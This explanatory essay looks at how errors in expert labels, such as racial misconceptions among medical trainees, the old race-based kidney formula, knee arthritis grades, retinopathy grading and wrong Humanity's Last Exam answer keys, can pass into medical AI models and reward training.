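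| False statement | Lay people (92) | First-years (63) | Second-years (72) | Third-years (59) | Residents (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people have thicker skin | 58% | 40% | 42% | 22% | 25% |
| Black people's blood clots more quickly | 39% | 29% | 17% | 3% | 4% |
| Black people age more slowly | 23% | 21% | 28% | 12% | 14% |
| Black people's nerve endings are less sensitive | 20% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 4% |
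| Black people have stronger immune systems | 14% | 21% | 15% | 3% | 4% |
| White people have larger brains | 12% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 false statements | 22.4% | 14.9% | 15.9% | 4.8% | 7.1% |

The statement about thicker skin was the most widely accepted in every group. Suppose raters who accept it prefer an answer that repeats it, while everyone else prefers a correction. With lay people's labels, the Bradley-Terry formula would score the false answer 0.32 higher than the correction, and a majority of five raters would choose it about 65% of the time. With residents' labels, it would score 1.10 lower, and a majority of five would choose it about 10% of the time. If only one resident labeled each comparison, the false answer would still be chosen a quarter of the time.

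The study doesn't show that medical teaching caused the difference. First-years had received little of it, yet they already accepted fewer false statements than the lay people, perhaps because medical schools select students who know more biology. Second-years did no better than first-years. The large drop in false beliefs came in the third year, when American students usually start working in hospitals, but Hoffman and colleagues surveyed different people at each stage rather than following the same people through training.

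Responses on bone density suggest that teaching can also spread a claim. The statement that Black people have denser, stronger bones was accepted by 25% of first-years, 78% of second-years, 41% of third-years and 29% of residents. Hoffman and colleagues do not explain the jump in the second year, but a recent lecture could have caused it.

The trainees also held these beliefs less firmly than the percentages suggest. The study counted anyone who chose "possibly true" as accepting a statement, and the trainees' average rating of the false statements was close to "probably untrue". All the students attended one university. The residents came from several sites, but the 25% who accepted the statement about skin were only seven people. Hoffman and colleagues did not survey fully trained doctors, whom developers are more likely to hire as medical experts.

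### From beliefs to pain ratings

The same trainees also judged two invented patients, one with a broken ankle and one with a kidney stone. Each trainee saw one Black and one white patient, and the researchers varied which patient had which condition. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a painkiller. Hoffman and colleagues consulted ten experienced physicians to set a standard for treatment. Nine recommended a narcotic for the ankle and eight for the kidney stone, in line with World Health Organization guidelines, so the researchers counted a narcotic as the accurate choice.

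Trainees whose belief in the false statements was one standard deviation above average rated the Black patient's pain 0.45 points lower than the white patient's. They were 15 percentage points less likely to recommend accurate treatment for the Black patient than for the white patient. Trainees one standard deviation below average rated the Black patient's pain 0.48 points higher, and their treatment recommendations did not differ significantly by race.

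If these trainees were rating AI answers, a belief about skin or nerves could affect their labels on a question that mentions neither. They might prefer an answer that recommends a weaker painkiller for a Black patient, and a fact-checker would find no false statement in it.

But false beliefs do not always lead to biased judgments. In the working paper *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment*, Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues analysed the 111 non-white trainees from the same study. These trainees accepted the false statements about as often as white trainees did, and 42% accepted the one about skin, but their false beliefs did not predict biased pain ratings or treatment choices. They may not have used the beliefs, or they may have corrected for them. This group was smaller, so a weak link would have been harder to detect, but the difference between the two groups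 was statistically significant.

Neither analysis shows that the beliefs caused the biased judgments, because the researchers could not assign beliefs at random. The patients were also invented, so nobody could compare the ratings with what a patient felt. Research on knee X-rays has shown that doctors' labels can miss what even real patients feel.

### A multiplier that came from specialists

Few lay people have an opinion about how to calculate kidney function, though many have one about skin. For more than twenty years, American laboratories calculated kidney function with formulas that gave Black patients higher scores than other patients with the same test results.

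The standard measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is difficult, so laboratories usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. A high creatinine level suggests that the kidneys are filtering poorly.

The first widely used formula, published in 1999, raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%. As Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, its developers justified this by saying that Black people have more muscle on average. A 2009 formula reduced the increase to 15.9%. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it was

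estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 (if Black)

A 60-year-old white man with a creatinine level of 3.5 has an estimated GFR of about 18. For a Black man of the same age and creatinine level, the formula multiplies this by 1.159, which gives about 21. American doctors can generally refer a patient for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20, so only the white man would qualify. The multiplication would also put any Black patient whose original estimate was between about 17.3 and 20 above the cutoff.

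In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the multiplier. The task force worked for ten months, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists. In 2021, it recommended a new formula that researchers had fitted without race. The new formula gives both men in the example an estimate of about 19, so both would qualify.

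The American transplant network required the new formula from July 2022. From January 2023, transplant centres also had to identify Black patients who would have joined the waiting list sooner without the multiplier, and credit them with the lost time. At one large centre in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 patients regained a mean of 2.7 years. Another 104 candidates regained no time because the centre could not find the old laboratory results needed.

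This case resembles the last row of the first section's table, where experts share an error and lay people have no particular view. In 2019, a kidney specialist following standard guidance would have marked down an AI answer that left out the multiplier, and a physician writing a rubric for such answers might have required it. Adding more specialists that year would only have made the labels more consistent. By 2022, the same specialist should have preferred the answer without the multiplier, but a developer still using the 2019 labels would have kept rewarding the old formula.

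The profession eventually corrected itself, but the challenge did not start with a consensus of senior specialists. In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) attributes the start of the debate to students and activists, who he thinks were wrong.

### The case for keeping the adjustment

The multiplier is harder to dismiss than the belief about thicker skin. Williams points out that researchers calculated it by comparing creatinine levels with directly measured GFR, not from an assumption about muscle. They found that Black Americans had more creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function. Muscle was a proposed explanation for this pattern, so the multiplier could improve the estimates even if the explanation was wrong.

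He also argues that the replacement made the estimates worse overall. The table shows each formula's median error against measured GFR in a separate group of patients. A positive number means the formula overestimated kidney function.

| Formula | Error for Black patients | Error for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2021, without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

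With the new formula, the typical error stayed about the same size for Black patients but changed direction, and it grew for everyone else. Williams cites a projection that the formula would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from about 5.5 million adults who are not Black and add one for 434,000 Black adults.

Overestimating kidney function can delay treatment or a transplant, while underestimating it can lead to unnecessary treatment. Which error is worse depends partly on values, so two specialists who accept every number in the table could still prefer different formulas.

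The explanation based on muscle remains disputed. Obayemi and colleagues call it a misconception with no evidence to support it. Williams cites a national survey in which Black Americans had 11% more muscle on average than white Americans. He acknowledges an earlier study in which accounting for muscle did not remove the difference in creatinine, but says the study measured muscle too imprecisely to settle the matter. He also accepts that for patients in several African countries, where he says people have less muscle, the formula is more accurate without the multiplier. If he is right, the formula used race as a proxy for muscle, which doctors could try to measure in each patient.

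Race adjustments can also help Black patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied predictions of bowel cancer among 77,836 American adults. A recorded family history predicted cancer in white participants but not in Black participants, probably because Black participants' recorded histories were less complete. A formula that ignored race therefore underestimated Black participants' risk. With race added, Black participants made up 74% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66%, which could give more of them access to screening. A rater who rejected every race adjustment would therefore sometimes be wrong, although this finding does not justify the kidney multiplier.

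More recent evidence on kidney function supports parts of both positions. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, an English study published in January 2026, found that dropping the multiplier did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black patients, but that the 2021 creatinine formula was still less accurate for them than for white patients. It found no evidence of such a difference for formulas that also used cystatin C, another substance in the blood. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, an American meta-analysis, found that formulas combining the two substances overestimated GFR by an average of 1.8 in both Black and non-Black patients, although the figure for Black patients was imprecise. Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine may therefore do more to settle the question than consulting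 another panel of specialists.

### What language models said in 2023 and 2024

Language models have repeated both the false beliefs and the old formulas. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

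All four models made mistakes about kidney function and lung capacity. The question about how to calculate estimated GFR didn't mention race, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both used race in some of their answers. Some answers justified this with claims about Black people's muscle mass. The models gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question described the patient as Black.

All four models also gave false information about differences in skin thickness, but correctly rejected the claim that white people have larger brains. Hoffman and colleagues' participants likewise accepted the statement about skin far more often than the one about brains. But the wording of the questions could also explain the models' answers. The researchers asked the models to "tell me about" differences in skin thickness, which assumes that differences exist, but asked a yes-or-no question about brain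 size.

A year later, Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, gave Hoffman and colleagues' whole test to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. They created a "twin" of each of the 222 trainees by telling the model that person's age, sex and stage of training. Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements and GPT-4 accepted 9%, compared with 12% for the trainees.

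The models' pain ratings did not differ by race overall. But when a set of answers contained more false beliefs, the Black patient was less likely to receive a high pain rating. This link was similar for models and people, but its size is very uncertain. The 24% figure is also hard to interpret, because a model playing a second-year student might accept a statement that it would reject when answering a patient.

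Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, avoided this problem by not asking about beliefs. They invented 20,000 patients and asked three models to estimate each patient's GFR from age, sex, creatinine level and race. They then fitted the standard kidney formula to the models' answers to find the multiplier each model was in effect using for Black patients.

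| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | What it does to an estimate of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |

GPT-4's multiplier was almost the same as the one in the 2009 formula, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was closer to the 21% increase in the 1999 formula. Both models came out after the task force recommended dropping race. Someone who asked either model only for a number would have seen no sign that it depended on the patient's race.

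### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and no one appears to have published a test of 2025 or 2026 models using Omiye and colleagues' questions or Hoffman and colleagues' statements. Researchers have tested newer models for racial bias in other ways, but those tests provide little evidence about whether the models still repeat these beliefs.

In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, about childhood obesity. None used stigmatising language when the question did not mention the child's race. The researchers also described pairs of ten-year-olds of different races, told the models that all other conditions were equal, and asked which child was at higher risk. Most models chose the Black or Hispanic child over the white child on most topics.

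Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so the models may have been repeating a true population statistic. Applying it to a question in which circumstances did not differ was poor reasoning, but that is a different error from believing that one group has thicker skin.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, a June 2026 study of radiology cases, gives a more reassuring result. When GPT-5 made diagnoses from written descriptions, its accuracy did not differ significantly by race. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small differences among male patients. The researchers made 108 comparisons between racial groups, and about five would normally appear significant by chance. A model could pass this test despite having learned false beliefs about skin or kidneys, because those beliefs would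 rarely affect a radiology diagnosis.

### Medical advice that has since changed

The kidney formula is one of many pieces of medical advice that experts have withdrawn or revised. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose accepted answers had changed. The models' answers matched the older accepted answers better than the latest ones. The researchers read the explanations for wrong answers and found that the models often relied on old research reviews.

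*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. The researchers asked models what clinical guidelines recommended in a particular year. The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate for superseded guidelines as for current ones.

The two findings are compatible because a model may do poorly at identifying which recommendation applied in 2012 and still give outdated advice when a question does not mention a year. The type of source may matter too. When a major guideline changes, many websites report it. A new review of a less prominent treatment may attract little attention, so older reviews may still make up most of a model's training data on that treatment.

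Giving a model the current guideline considerably improves its recommendations. In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, researchers tested GPT-4 on five invented hepatitis B cases, days after the World Health Organization updated its guidelines. GPT-4's recommendations agreed with the new guidelines 91% of the time when it had access to the text and 51% of the time without it.

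Newer models still make mistakes with text they are given. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to clinical recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline. Another AI model then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything important about the new advice.

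The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes and was clinically correct on 91.6%, but fully applied only 77.9%. For example, a model might recognise that a guideline now recommends a drug for fewer patients but leave out one of the conditions for prescribing it.

Models probably kept old advice in only a minority of these failures. Zeng and colleagues analysed the errors of a small model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. It failed to fully apply 41.5% of the changes, but kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. Telling it to prioritise the new evidence reduced the latter figure to 4.3% but barely changed how often it applied the changes in full.

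Human raters could also work from the current guideline. This would be cheaper than hiring people who already know it, and it would help with beliefs that are out of date. It would not have helped with the kidney multiplier before 2021, because the guideline then recommended a formula that used race.

### Pretraining text or human feedback?

None of these studies shows how the models came to make their errors. Omiye and colleagues note that the internet text and textbooks used in pretraining may contain outdated or inaccurate medical information, and suggest that RLHF may have corrected some answers on sensitive subjects, such as race and genetics. Because the companies had not disclosed enough about how they trained the models, the researchers could not tell why a model got some questions right and others wrong.

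The kidney multiplier could easily have come from pretraining, since it appeared in medical writing for two decades. Raters might then have rewarded it, penalised it or never seen a question about it. Deb and Rodman found that Gemini Pro accepted false statements about as often as Hoffman and colleagues' lay participants did, and GPT-4 about as often as the trainees. These similar totals are not evidence that Google used lay raters and OpenAI used medical ones, and the specific statements each model accepted may differ from those its comparison group accepted.

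Testing a model at each stage of training, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy, would help separate the two sources. If a model already used a multiplier of about 1.16 before any human had rated its answers, the raters could not have introduced it. Researchers could then measure whether training on specialists' labels made the multiplier larger or smaller, and repeat the test with labels from before and after 2021.

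## Models trained on doctors' readings of knee X-rays and eye scans

In the language model studies, researchers could not trace an error from raters' labels to the finished model. Errors are easier to trace in medical imaging, where researchers train a network directly on doctors' readings and can then compare its output with something other than those readings.

Like reward models, these networks learn to agree with human labels, whether or not the labels are right. Training adjusts an image network until its output matches the grade a doctor gave the image, so the network also learns mistakes that most doctors make.

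A network can also match the labels for the wrong reason. Mullainathan (2021), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, describes a Google network that seemed very good at finding disease in chest X-rays. The team then found that it was relying on pen marks radiologists had made to note problems. A reward model can make a similar error by relying on an answer's length and confidence.

### The standard grade for knee arthritis

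Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). They look mainly for bony growths at the edge of the joint, called osteophytes, and for a narrower space between the bones. Grade 2 requires definite osteophytes, while grade 4 requires large ones, a much narrower joint space and deformed bone ends.

Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando (2016), in *Classifications in Brief*, trace the scale to a 1957 paper by Kellgren and Lawrence. Kellgren had studied rheumatism in coal miners in north-west England and found that observers disagreed widely about X-rays of hands. To test the scale, two readers graded 510 X-rays of various joints from 85 people aged 55 to 64 in an urban population. Obermeyer, in *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, points out that the original studies did not mention the subjects' race or sex.

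The two readers agreed well about knees, with a correlation of 0.83, but readers can agree on a grade that does not reflect the state of the joint. A later study, reviewed by Kohn and colleagues, compared the grade with the damage surgeons saw through a camera inside the knee. The correlation was only 0.30 for standard front-view X-rays and 0.42 for X-rays taken with the knee bent.

The scale also doesn't cover arthritis behind the kneecap, and it has no grade that properly fits a knee that has lost cartilage without growing osteophytes. Even so, some insurers won't approve a knee replacement until the doctor reports the grade.

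### Training a network on patients' pain

Black Americans with knee arthritis report more pain than white Americans whose X-rays have the same grade. Researchers had mostly looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress or poorer access to painkillers. In a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*, the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues tested whether the extra pain could come from something inside the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

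Pierson's team used data from 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Over four years, they had repeated X-rays and answered questions about the pain in each knee, which gave 36,369 observations. The answers produce a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The team trained a network to predict this score from the X-ray alone, using 2,877 of the patients, and tested it on the other 1,295.

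In the test group, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients, nearly all of whom were white. To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity could account for, the team fitted a regression:

pain score = a + b × (1 if Black, 0 if not) + c × severity

Here b is the gap that remains between Black and other patients whose knees are equally severe by that measure.

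| Measure of severity | Racial gap that remains | Share of racial gap accounted for | Share of income gap | Share of education gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – | – | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network trained on pain | 6.1 points | 43% | 32% | 30% |

The network accounted for 43% of the racial gap, 4.7 times as much as the grade's 9%. The 95% confidence interval for the network's share is 33% to 56%, and even the lower end is well above the grade's share.

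As a check on their methods, the team trained a network of the same design to predict the grade itself. Its output accounted for 87% of the variation in radiologists' grades. A network that matches the grade this closely would probably account for little more of the racial gap than the grade does.

Health Imaging's *Neural network stages knee osteoarthritis on x-rays better than MSK radiologists* reports that a network other researchers trained on 32,116 graded X-rays from the same collection outperformed specialist radiologists. But being good at assigning grades doesn't help a network with anything the grades leave out.

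The pain-trained network predicted pain better than the grade even when the team sorted its predictions into five levels of the same sizes as the five grades, so its advantage did not come only from finer scoring. The levels matched the grades for only 49% of knees. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. The rest may include signs of disease that radiologists do not record, but the team could not identify what the network was using.

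Pierson's team did not discard the radiologists' work. During training, they minimised

(error in predicted pain)² + λ × (sum of squared errors in predicting the 19 radiological features)

The first term kept predicting pain as the main goal. The second term steered the network towards features that doctors consider meaningful, and λ set how much that term counted. Expert labels can therefore help a model learn without being the final standard of what is correct.

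The benefit also depended on which patients were in the training data. When the team removed every Black patient, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average. Changing the label therefore helped even without any Black patients, and including them roughly doubled the benefit.

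### Is reported pain a better label?

An outcome label comes from what later happened or was measured, not from anyone's opinion. Reported pain only partly fits this definition, because two people with identical knees may give different answers if one is more stressed or has taken a painkiller. Still, patients are describing their own experience, so the label does not depend on a doctor's beliefs about how much pain Black patients feel. Such beliefs biased some medical trainees' ratings.

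Obermeyer, a member of the team, answers the objection by arguing that if a knee X-ray predicts pain, the pain is in the knee. Jure Leskovec, another member, makes the same point in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), saying that even AI would fail to capture pain that came from elsewhere. On this view, stress and mood add noise to the pain scores, which makes them harder for the network to predict but does not create a pattern in the X-rays.

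That argument has a gap, because an X-ray can contain clues about the patient as well as the joint. Body weight, for example, is probably visible in the soft tissue around the knee. A network that recognised groups of people who report more pain could predict pain without learning anything about arthritis.

The team therefore accounted for race, income and education, and the network still predicted pain. It also predicted pain better than the grade within each of these groups and within each band of body weight. The network trained without Black patients could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap.

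The network also predicted future pain. Among patients who started with equal pain, those whose predicted pain was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

The network is still not a good measure of one person's pain. It explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade, and left more than half of the racial gap unexplained. In a summary of press coverage of the study, UNC School of Medicine notes that psychological and social factors, including stress caused by racism, also need attention.

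The choice of label could still affect who gets treatment. Replacing the grade with the network's measure would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. The team could not test whether surgery would help these additional patients.

### Eye specialists who discussed their disagreements

The knee scale left something out, but doctors grading diabetic eye disease often miss signs that their scale already includes. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues studied diabetic retinopathy in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (2017). In this disease, diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye, using five grades that run from no disease to the most advanced.

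Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until all three agreed. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussing them. The table shows how well each method identified moderate or worse disease, with the specialists' agreed grades taken as correct.

| Method | Cases found | Other photographs correctly ruled out |
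|---|---|---|
| One ophthalmologist | 75–76% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| One retina specialist | 74–82% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |

Two of the three retina specialists, working alone, found slightly fewer cases than any of the ophthalmologists. This is surprising because the retina specialists had more training in this disease and had also set the standard. A vote among three ophthalmologists found more cases than any single retina specialist.

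Discussion changed 113 of the retina specialists' majority grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade. The majority grades had missed 25 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease.

Most of these misses look like oversights rather than shared misconceptions. If the three specialists had missed cases independently at their individual rates, exactly two would have missed the same case about 12% of the time, and the actual figure was 11.9%. A vote among more graders would therefore probably have helped too. If seven independent graders each missed 23% of cases, their majority vote would miss only about 5%.

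A retina specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the agreed grade. The most common reason, in 36% of them, was that the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens, that can look like disease. In 16%, the disagreement was over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed, which can decide whether the disease counts as mild or moderate.

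Errors caused by artefacts are less random, because the same speck of dust can appear in many photographs and mislead several graders each time. Krause and colleagues considered discussion critical for correcting these mistakes.

During discussion, the specialists also found that the official definitions were unclear in some cases, such as whether an eye with numerous bleeds had moderate or severe disease, and they adopted more precise ones. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from agreeing on a convention, and another panel might have chosen a different one.

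Graders can resolve disagreements without meeting in person. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019) tested an online system in which retina specialists took turns reviewing disputed images until they agreed. AI developers could use a similar system with remote expert annotators.

### What a small set of agreed labels did for the model

Discussion takes a lot of time, so Krause and colleagues had specialists discuss only 3,737 of the roughly 1.67 million images used to develop the network. They used the resulting labels to choose between designs and settings, such as how detailed the input images should be, rather than to train the network directly.

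They measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen eye with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. The table shows the AUC for moderate or worse disease in the separate set of 1,813 photographs.

| Network | Judged by the specialists' majority vote | Judged by the grades agreed in discussion |
|---|---|---|
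| Earlier network | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier network with more detailed images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final network | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The share of pairs that the network ranked wrongly, judged by the agreed grades, fell from 5.8% to 1.4%. The abstract of the journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning* (2018), reports a slightly larger improvement, from 93.4% of pairs ranked correctly to 98.6%. But the final network also had more training images, more detailed input and a newer design, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the agreed labels.

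The labels had a clearer effect on how much detailed images seemed to help. More detail raised the network's AUC for detecting mild or worse disease by only about 1% when the researchers judged it against the majority vote. When they judged it against the agreed grades, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984.

The likely reason is that the majority had called 58 of the 125 mild cases healthy. A microaneurysm might cover one pixel or less in the earlier network's images, but it covered about seven in the more detailed ones. The added detail let a network detect these signs, but doing so did little to raise its score when the labels had missed them too. An AI developer who tests reward models on flawed expert labels could likewise underrate a model that is better at finding errors.

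The final network matched the agreed grades about as closely as an individual ophthalmologist did, even though nobody had discussed its training labels. One would expect this if many of the errors in those labels were random.

### Errors that discussion cannot find

Discussing disagreements can't catch a mistake that all the graders make. In Krause and colleagues' procedure, a photograph that all three specialists called healthy kept that label without further review. If all three had missed a sign of disease, the grade treated as correct would have been wrong, and the study could not have detected the error.

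Sometimes the photograph lacks the evidence needed for a diagnosis. Diabetes can also make the centre of the retina swell, but doctors generally need a three-dimensional view or a different kind of scan to diagnose this reliably. The researchers used visible deposits on the retina as a substitute, so three specialists could agree completely about the deposits and still be wrong about the swelling.

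Radiologists could spend an hour discussing a painful knee that has lost cartilage but has no osteophytes, apply the Kellgren-Lawrence scale correctly and still give the knee a low grade. The patient's pain is evidence from outside the scale, so it can show that the scale leaves something out. Discussion helps when at least one expert has noticed the problem, but outcomes such as pain can reveal problems that none of them was looking for.

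### Outcome labels can mislead too

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, warn that a model trained on a poor substitute for what matters can reproduce racial bias on a larger scale. Mullainathan gives the example of a system that American health providers used to choose patients for extra help with chronic illnesses. It predicted how much care patients would use instead of how ill they were.

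The predictions of care use were accurate for both Black and white patients. But Black patients used less care than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to it. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 28% more chronic illness than white patients. Removing the bias would have raised Black patients' share of those enrolled from 18% to 47%. The label came from records and not from anyone's opinion, but it measured how much care patients used instead of how ill they were.

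Developers can face a choice of labels even for a familiar diagnosis. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) asks which variable a model of heart attacks should predict. It could be a protein in the blood or a pattern in the heart's electrical activity, and the two may not identify the same patients.

Doctors' decisions also affect which outcomes get recorded. A hospital usually confirms a blocked artery only if a doctor orders the test. In a working paper, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors gave too much weight to symptoms that fit the stereotype of a heart attack. A patient with unusual symptoms might therefore go home untested. If a developer treated the missing result as negative, the model would learn the doctors' mistake. To look for missed cases, the researchers checked what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days.

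### Newer knee models and the lesson for reward models

Researchers still train new knee models on the old grade. *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning* describes a recent network for assigning the five grades, developed partly because radiologists apply them inconsistently. A network can apply the scale more consistently than people do, but this does not add what the scale leaves out.

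Other researchers try to predict how the disease will develop. *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this with X-rays and a small amount of clinical information. Prediction avoids the grade's limitations only if the target is something like future pain or surgery, because a model that predicts a patient's grade in five years is still predicting a radiologist's reading.

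Convenience is one reason for relying on the grade. Obermeyer notes that hospitals already store X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, while X-rays linked to patients' reports of pain are much harder to find.

Developers of reward models have a similar problem, since expert opinions are easier to collect than outcomes. Replacing those opinions may help them less than it helped Pierson's team, because an X-ray contains physical evidence that a network can learn to use from better labels. An AI answer about a drug contains no new evidence about whether the drug works, so a reward model would need to have learned that elsewhere.

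Errors in a reward model can also do more damage than errors in a model that grades knee X-rays, because training shifts a language model's answers toward those the reward model scores higher.

Developers could start by using outcomes only for testing. Krause and colleagues used carefully checked labels for a tiny fraction of their images to choose between model designs. A few thousand questions with known outcomes might help a developer choose between reward models trained on expert opinion, if the questions covered subjects that the experts were likely to get wrong.

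## Exam questions written and checked by experts

Developers also buy expert knowledge as exam questions with answer keys. They use most of these questions to test finished models, but this kind of key can also be used to train a model, as physician-written marking schemes can for open-ended medical answers. Exam keys are useful evidence because other specialists have checked them. Those audits show how often the experts' labels were wrong, but not what the experts believed or how any model changed as a result.

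### How an answer key becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares a model's final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The developer needs no reward model. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe a standard version in which the model answers each question several times. Each answer then gets an "advantage" that compares it with the rest of the group:

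advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and four of the answers match the key. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each matching answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If the key is wrong, the calculation is the same and training pushes the model towards the false answer.

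If none of the 16 answers match the answer key, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong key therefore does the most direct harm when the model already sometimes gives that wrong answer. An expert's slip in a long calculation may produce a number that no model ever gives, but a popular misconception is much more likely to turn up among the 16 answers.

### Writing and checking Humanity's Last Exam

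Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote them for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that each question writer supplied an answer and a worked explanation of why it was right.

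Leading AI models tried each question first, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered correctly. Expert reviewers then looked at the remaining questions, but they did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes.

Five minutes is very little time for a question meant to be hard even for specialists. The paid programmers in OpenAI's study had ten times as long and still missed many bugs.

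### How many of the answers are wrong?

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis.

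Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse ran a literature-searching agent called Crow on 321 questions and brought in independent specialists. The literature supported about half of the official answers, and about a fifth depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence. Some questions were close to trivia, such as one about the rarest noble gas on Earth in a particular year.

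The organisers then commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of questions, and that the figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the number of objections needed to call an answer wrong.

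Either rule can give the wrong result. Suppose three reviewers each mistakenly object to 3% of correct answers, independently of one another. If one objection is enough to mark an answer wrong, they would reject about 9% of the correct answers. Requiring two objections would reject almost none, but it would also accept a wrong answer that only one reviewer knew enough to challenge.

FutureHouse looked for conflict with published papers, whereas the organisers asked whether experts agreed. An author with years of laboratory experience may know something that no paper reports, or that a paper gets wrong. FutureHouse's standard would count that author's answer as an error, but other experts might accept it.

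Even the lower estimates are high for such an important exam. Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% across all subjects. Physics looks similar. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 HLE physics questions, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

### Correcting the exam

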